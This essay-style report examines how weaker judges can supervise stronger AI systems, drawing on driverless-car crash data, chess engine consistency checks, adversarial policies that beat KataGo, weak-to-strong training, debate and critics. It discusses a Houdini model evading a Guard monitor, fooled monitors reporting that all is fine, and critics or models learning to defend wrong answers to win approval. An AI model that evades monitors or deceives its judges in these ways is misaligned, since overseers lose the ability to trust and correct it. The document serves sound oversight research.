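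Waymo uses a different model, called NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The response time depends on how quickly events contradict what the driver expected, so the modelled driver responds sooner to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. The delays in the last three rows below are assumed for illustration, and the braking is the same throughout.

| Driver | Delay before braking | Gap needed |
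|---|---|---|
| "Competent and careful" model | 1.15 s | 21 m |
| Attentive driver who responds in 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 17.5 m |
| Machine that responds in 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 11.5 m |
| "Competent and careful" model after looking away for 2 s | 3.15 s | 41 m |

If the gap is 15 metres, neither human driver can avoid the crash by braking, but the machine can. A regulator may reasonably excuse a car for failing to do what no careful person could. Building the same excuse into a training reward would be a mistake, because the reward would no longer favour stopping in time.

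Waymo reported in 2022 that, in simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes, NIEON, a model of a driver who never looks away, would have avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's own system 75%. A person that attentive would therefore have much of the system's advantage over real drivers, though no real person is always that attentive.

### Crash rates on public roads

The best evidence from real roads concerns Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury-reported crashes per mile than the human benchmark and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less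 frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly less common.

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), one analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent cars with driver-assistance features, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles might explain only a small part of the difference.

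The 92% reduction is based on very few events. In its account of the study, Waymo reported two injury claims, compared with 26 expected at the human rate. If claims arrive independently, a count of two is compatible with a long-run average from 0.24 to 7.2. The reduction could therefore be between 72% and 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right.

Critics have most reason to question the crash rate for human drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for the whole United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The second rate is 33 times the first, because city streets are busier and the study counted crashes differently. A driverless car in San Francisco could look much more dangerous or much safer than human drivers, depending on which rate its owner quotes. Drivers also leave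 many minor crashes unreported, while driverless-car companies must report theirs to the federal regulator. Kusano and colleagues corrected for this underreporting, but too large a correction would make Waymo's cars look safer than they are compared with human drivers.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. Suppose human drivers have 30 intersection crashes and 70 others, and a driverless fleet has 3 and 35 over the same distance. Intersection crashes fall from 30% of the total to 8%, so the share of other crashes rises to 92% even though their number halves. A study of the mix can therefore support the finding about intersections, but it can't show whether a fleet is safer overall.

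One company's safety record does not apply to another. An early comparison in San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found that Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles than human ride-hail drivers and that its rival Cruise had significantly more. The comparison covered only about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three quarters of a million from Cruise.

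Waymo's injury record is good evidence that a machine can outperform the average driver on the streets where it operates. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of rewards, because a production car combines sensors, maps, rules and several kinds of training, and a crash rate measures only their combined effect.

### Deaths and near misses

Deaths are too rare to compare in the same way. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as people. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about:

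exp(−r × n)

To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is no higher than the human one, this chance has to fall to 5% when r is the human rate, so n must be ln(20)/r. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 3.0 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. One death along the way raises the distance to about 435 million miles.

The same rule gives much shorter distances for more common events.

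| Event | Human rate | Distance without one for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, San Francisco ride-hail study | 1 per 24,800 km | 74,000 km |
| Police-reported crash, United States | 1 per 829,000 km | 2.5 million km |
| Death, United States | 1 per 148 million km | 442 million km |

Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have an 11% chance of covering that distance without a death. New software also weakens the evidence on safety, because an older version's record may not apply to the current one.

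Companies therefore rely on minor crashes, which *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes as common enough to track improvement over a few million miles. This works if whatever prevents minor crashes also prevents deaths, but a car could brake well in slow traffic and still make a rare, fatal mistake at high speed. The rarity of deaths limits training even more than measurement. A car that learned only from real deaths would receive almost no signal, so training depends on simulated crashes, near misses or people's estimates of danger.

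Some dangerous behaviour does not show up in crash statistics. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and Waymo recalled its software that December. American drivers must stop for these buses because children may cross in front of them. If no child steps out, a car that passes the bus arrives sooner without a collision, and the extra miles slightly lower its crash rate. A reward made of progress and collision penalties would favour passing the bus whenever the road looked clear, although anyone watching from the pavement would know that the car should have stopped.

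## Weaker judges supervising stronger players

A person who would lose every game to a chess engine can still catch a mistake it makes if the mistake breaks a rule the person understands. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such mistakes in Leela, the open-source version of AlphaZero. They gave it positions that must have the same value under the rules of chess and compared its evaluations.

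### Boards that must have equal value

Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 is worth a quarter of a point in a game. Fluri and colleagues used four checks.

| Check | Why the values should match | Differ by more than 0.05 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | Direction matters only for pawns and castling | 20.2% | 0.09% |
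| Play the engine's recommended move | The value already assumes best play | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | The player has no choice | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the White and Black positions | White's chances become Black's | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

For the first check, they made 200,000 random boards without pawns, tried all seven rotations and reflections of each, and recorded the largest difference in Leela's evaluation. About 180 boards had a difference above 0.5. The other checks used 400,000 positions from a database of real games. Pawnless positions are rare in master games, so the first check probably used positions less like those Leela had trained on.

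If Leela gives two equivalent boards values of 0.7 and 0.1, at least one value is wrong by 0.3 or more. A person can be sure of this without being able to judge either board. But the check doesn't show which value is wrong, and wrong values can pass it. An engine that gave every position a value of 0 would pass all four checks. Leela's developers could also make it pass the rotation check by averaging its values over a board's eight orientations, but the average might combine one correct value with seven wrong ones.

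Sometimes a failed consistency check leads to a position that people can judge for themselves. In a position from a master game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate. Anyone who plays through the checkmate can see that the first estimate was wrong.

Testing random boards is an inefficient way to find serious errors, so Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the boards with the largest differences and varies them to make new ones. With Leela examining 1,600 positions per evaluation, differences above 0.5 rose from 0.05% of random boards to between 0.2% and 0.5% of the boards found this way. The targeted search found up to nine times as many failures at a given threshold, although it found fewer small ones. Letting Leela search eight times as much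 reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

If a designer rewarded a learner for consistency, the learner might improve only on the rules that the reward includes. Fluri and colleagues saw a hint of this when they asked language models to forecast events. GPT-4 sometimes gave an event and its opposite probabilities whose sum was far from 100%. When they instructed it to answer both questions together, the share of serious contradictions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious contradictions between differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. This experiment changed the instructions, not the training, so it is only weak evidence about rewards.

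People can also expose an engine's errors by composing positions. *Diversifying AI* (2023) collected 53 chess puzzles that chess players had designed to trick computers and that AlphaZero often misjudges. Some are "fortresses", in which a side with far fewer pieces can hold out indefinitely. A player who would lose to AlphaZero from the starting position can understand why a fortress holds by seeing what the attacker can never reach, which doesn't require a long search.

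Both methods identify some of the engine's mistakes, but neither improves the rater's judgement of ordinary positions. A correct value still has to come from another source, such as a forced checkmate or the result of a game.

### Surrounded groups in Go

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a way to capture very large groups from KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then fills in the points around the ring. A person can see that the ring is running out of empty points and save it in time. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

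The researchers found this strategy by training another program, called an adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than any person. But the adversary is a weak Go player in general and loses to amateurs.

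The program that scored these games recorded every capture and loss correctly. KataGo's estimate was wrong even though it had trained entirely on correctly scored games. It had learned by playing against itself, and those games probably contained few rings of this kind, so their results did little to correct its evaluation of such rings. A correct reward can only correct mistakes that affect the games the learner plays.

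A correct score also depends on choosing the right rules. An earlier adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by tricking it into passing too early. Under the computer rules used, KataGo got no points for an area that still contained a few hopeless enemy stones. Human players normally agree to remove such stones before counting, and would have called many of these games wins for KataGo. The capture of a ring doesn't depend on this difference in scoring rules.

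In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. He didn't have to label any moves, because the results of the games taught the network what the rings were worth. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but researchers trained new ones. The table combines results from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, *Beyond the Board* and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

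| KataGo version | Search (visits per move) | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before training on rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before training on rings | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the win rates don't show that KataGo became easier to beat in 2024. But 65,536 visits is about a thousand times what Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. They also found a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

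Tseng and colleagues then tried two defences of their own. In the first, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but an adversary trained against it in the last round won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. These attacks look like minor variations to a person and are about equally easy to defend against.

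For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, a design common in language models. KataGo's developer had suspected that the old design judged groups by looking at small areas of the board, which would fail for a large ring of stones. The new program reached roughly the level of top professionals but still lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions with large rings.

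The problem seems to persist. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the known flaws of programs like KataGo, though it did not test a newer version. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, but The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had a two-stone handicap. The handicap was worth about 18 points. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes him as saying that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

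In the game Shin lost, KataGo's second move was one that people rarely play. Shin later estimated that it might have lost KataGo about a point, but said it had also made a month of his preparation useless. If he was right on both counts, a rater who deducted a point for the move would have missed its effect on the opponent.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

A learner might also correct its supervisor's mistakes by itself, if it already knows enough to recognise what the supervisor is trying to teach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting weak language models take the place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. They measured success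 by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

share recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct answers − small model)

Suppose the small model solves 30% of a set of chess puzzles and the large one solves 70% after training on correct solutions. If the large model solves 46% after training on the small model's answers, it has recovered 16 of the 40 percentage points, or 40% of the gap. A share of 0 means it does no better than the small model.

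For chess, Burns and colleagues tested models on finding the best first move in Lichess puzzles. Learners recovered more than 40% of the gap in some cases when the supervisor was only slightly weaker than the learner, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. For any given supervisor, larger learners recovered a smaller share.

Burns and colleagues got better results on chess puzzles by training in smaller steps. The weakest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for a still larger one, and so on through two intermediate models. The largest models benefited most. This seems to work because recovery in chess was good across small gaps and poor across large ones. The same procedure made little difference on language tasks, where recovery did not shrink as the gap grew.

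Of their three kinds of task, the one most like how developers train reward models gave the worst result. Stronger models learned to predict which of two chatbot answers human raters had preferred, using a weak model's predictions as the labels. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

On the 22 language tasks, the largest learners often recovered more than half the gap. An extra training term rewarded the learner for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. When the weakest supervisor taught the strongest learner, this term raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

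Learners picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. With unlimited data and ordinary training, a learner should copy its supervisor exactly and so perform no better. In the preference experiment, learners with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse as they fitted the labels more closely. Stopping training at the best moment would have helped, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Larger learners copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to predict.

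That may not apply to people. Burns and colleagues point out that a future system might easily predict human mistakes because it will have read so much human writing. Their learners had also already read human writing about the tasks, so some of the right answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. A program such as AlphaZero starts from random play, so it would have no earlier knowledge for weak labels to bring out.

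Training on weak labels can therefore take a stronger model past its supervisor's level, by an amount that depends on the task and the gap in ability between them. Burns and colleagues could measure the improvement only because they had the puzzle solutions. They also repeatedly checked their methods against correct answers during development, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks for later tests.

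### Teaching the judge

Another way to narrow the gap is to make the judge stronger. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts for Schut and colleagues, and they improved at solving puzzles by very different amounts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles at each stage for the first three grandmasters and 16 for the fourth. If so, the gains are five, three, two and one extra puzzles. The gain of one puzzle could easily be chance, and the puzzles may not have been equally hard at both stages.

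AlphaZero supplied the answer key, so the scores measure how far the grandmasters came to agree with it, even where it was wrong. Such training raises the limit on a rater's skill towards the engine's level, but a rater who has learned everything from the engine will struggle to notice the kinds of position it misjudges.

### Letting two systems argue

Debate has two strong systems argue in front of the judge, without making the judge any stronger. Suppose one system claims that a bishop sacrifice wins for White, and the other denies it. The second system chooses Black's best reply, the first chooses White's answer, and they continue. After three moves each, the judge has followed one line out of the roughly 730 million that the position offers. If the line ends in checkmate, or if White has lost a bishop for nothing, a beginner can see which system was right.

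The single line is informative because each system picks the moves that most weaken the other's case. If the sacrifice wins, the first system can answer every reply, and if it doesn't, the second can choose a reply that refutes it.

*The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper about when an AI system should ask for human oversight, summarises the main theoretical result on debate. If both debaters play optimally, a judge with modest time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. Roughly, these are questions a computer could answer with modest memory, though it might need an astronomical amount of time. A typical example is deciding who wins a board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves.

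Real debaters don't play optimally. If two copies of KataGo debated a position with a vulnerable ring, both would probably rate the ring as safe, and neither would mention it. The judge might then choose the wrong side even after following every argument correctly. So debate is limited by what the debaters can discover and what the judge can follow, rather than by what the judge can discover. *The Oversight Game* also summarises experiments from 2024 in which weak language models judged strong ones. Oversight worked in some conditions but failed when the gap in ability was too large.

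Two systems debating a chess move can always play the game to its end, where a program can determine the result without a judge. But they can't settle a debate about driving this way, because neither system can prove how other drivers would have reacted to a different manoeuvre.

### Splitting the question

A judge can also break a hard question into easier ones. To decide whether White's sacrifice wins, the judge could check whether White has a good answer to each of Black's replies. If Black has three sensible replies at each of four turns, there are 81 lines to check. A judge who is right about each line 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all 81 right only 44% of the time. One mistake can change the verdict, because a single good defence refutes the sacrifice. Someone also has to decide which three of the roughly 30 legal replies at each turn are sensible.

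Programs can avoid these errors when the rules settle every small question. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* examines programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive. The proof is a tree with a defence against every possible attack. To keep the tree small, the programs consider only the part of the board that can affect the group. The study analyses 83 full-board problems that the programs solved. The programs can replace a judge in such cases only because the rules of Go define exactly when a group has been captured. If people judge the small questions instead, they can get any of them wrong, and the mistakes can add up.

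### Critics and their mistakes

A critic is a system that looks for faults in another system's work and reports them to the judge. Burns and colleagues say that critiques, like splitting the question into parts, often rely on work being easier to check than to do. For example, a critic might point out that a chess move loses the queen in two moves, and a beginner who had missed this could confirm it on a board.

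The adversaries that beat KataGo are a kind of critic that demonstrates faults instead of describing them. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the first adversary's games and learned to trap rings of stones without a computer's help. He then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat any opponent almost every time. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that he later also carried out the gift attack by hand.

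Go players had used KataGo for about three years before this, apparently without exploiting the fault. People could easily understand the fault, but it took a program to find it, so a lack of human criticism in those years would have been poor evidence that KataGo's judgement was sound.

The adversary was rewarded according to the results of games, so it had to find real faults. If a critic were rewarded for a judge's approval instead, it could learn to invent convincing faults, much as the language models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to defend wrong answers. A critic therefore helps a judge catch faults it would otherwise miss when they are easy to confirm once pointed out, such as a lost queen. It helps much less when judging the criticism takes as much skill as judging the move.

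### Advisers who may be lying

Some chess players have tried to test this kind of supervision with people. In the Chess.com post *Deception chess*, LordWilmgaddark proposed a game in which an inexperienced player faces a medium-strength engine with help from three stronger advisers. Two of the advisers secretly want the player to lose. The player can question all three before choosing a move. In the first game, an outsider assigned the roles at random and the engine was Komodo 12, according to the honest adviser's account, *Deception Chess*.

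The player can't follow the majority, because the two liars can agree on a bad move. A liar can also give good advice for most of the game to earn trust. If a lie would be fatal at ten moments in a game, and the player detects each lie 95% of the time, the chance of detecting all ten is only about 60%. Training data can still be useful when a rater mislabels one clip in 20, but following one disastrous suggestion may lose the player the game.

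A single game cannot show whether weak players can recognise honest advice. The player might lose because the engine was too strong or because of a misunderstanding about notation. A proper test would repeat the game many times and compare the results with games where all three advisers were honest and games with no advisers. Individual positions might be more informative than whole games, especially if the best move has no quick tactical justification that the player could check alone.

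People seem to do better when their advisers make mistakes but don't try to mislead them. According to *Playing Chess With the Devil*, an older essay on combining chess programs, people who chose among several programs' suggestions beat the same programs playing alone. This worked even for people far below master strength, since they only had to choose well when the programs disagreed, not find the best move themselves. Chess programs have become much stronger since then, so a weak player's choices might now do more harm than good.

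In all these games, advice can help a player play better than they could alone, but the rules still decide who won. If nobody could tell who had won, a player who followed a dishonest adviser for the whole game might never learn that the advice was bad.

### How supervision changes with the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats supervision as a game between two language models, in which one, Houdini, tries to evade supervision and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it. Each model gets a separate Elo rating for each role, based on how often it wins. The paper relates both ratings to the model's general ability using a line that is flat for weak models, rises with ability, and then levels off.

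Greater general ability can improve a model's skill more in one role than in the other. Suppose that a Guard and a Houdini with general ratings of 1,000 are evenly matched, and that every further 100 points of general rating add 100 points to a model's skill as Houdini but only 50 to its skill as Guard. A Guard with a general rating of 1,200 then has a skill of 1,100, and wins 15% of the time against a Houdini with a general rating of 1,400. If skill as Guard also grew by 100 points for every 100 points of general rating, the Guard would win 24% of the time.

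The paper also considers chains of supervision, in which each system supervises a stronger one, much like the intermediate models in the chess-puzzle experiment. The Elo formula shows when a chain could help. Suppose the total gap between the first supervisor and the final system is 400 points, every step must succeed, and the outcomes are independent. The second column below assumes that supervising is as hard as evading supervision. The third assumes the Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability.

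| Number of steps | Chance that all succeed, no advantage | Chance that all succeed, 600-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 76% |
| 2 | 6% | 83% |
| 4 | 2% | 80% |

When supervising is easy, splitting the gap between a weaker judge and a stronger player into two steps helps, because each step is safer than supervising across the whole gap. Adding more steps raises the overall risk of failure. When supervising is as hard as evading supervision, a chain of supervisors makes failure more likely.

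Researchers can calculate such ratings only if they know who won each game. They can ensure this in an experiment, but in real use a Guard that Houdini has fooled would probably report that everything was fine.
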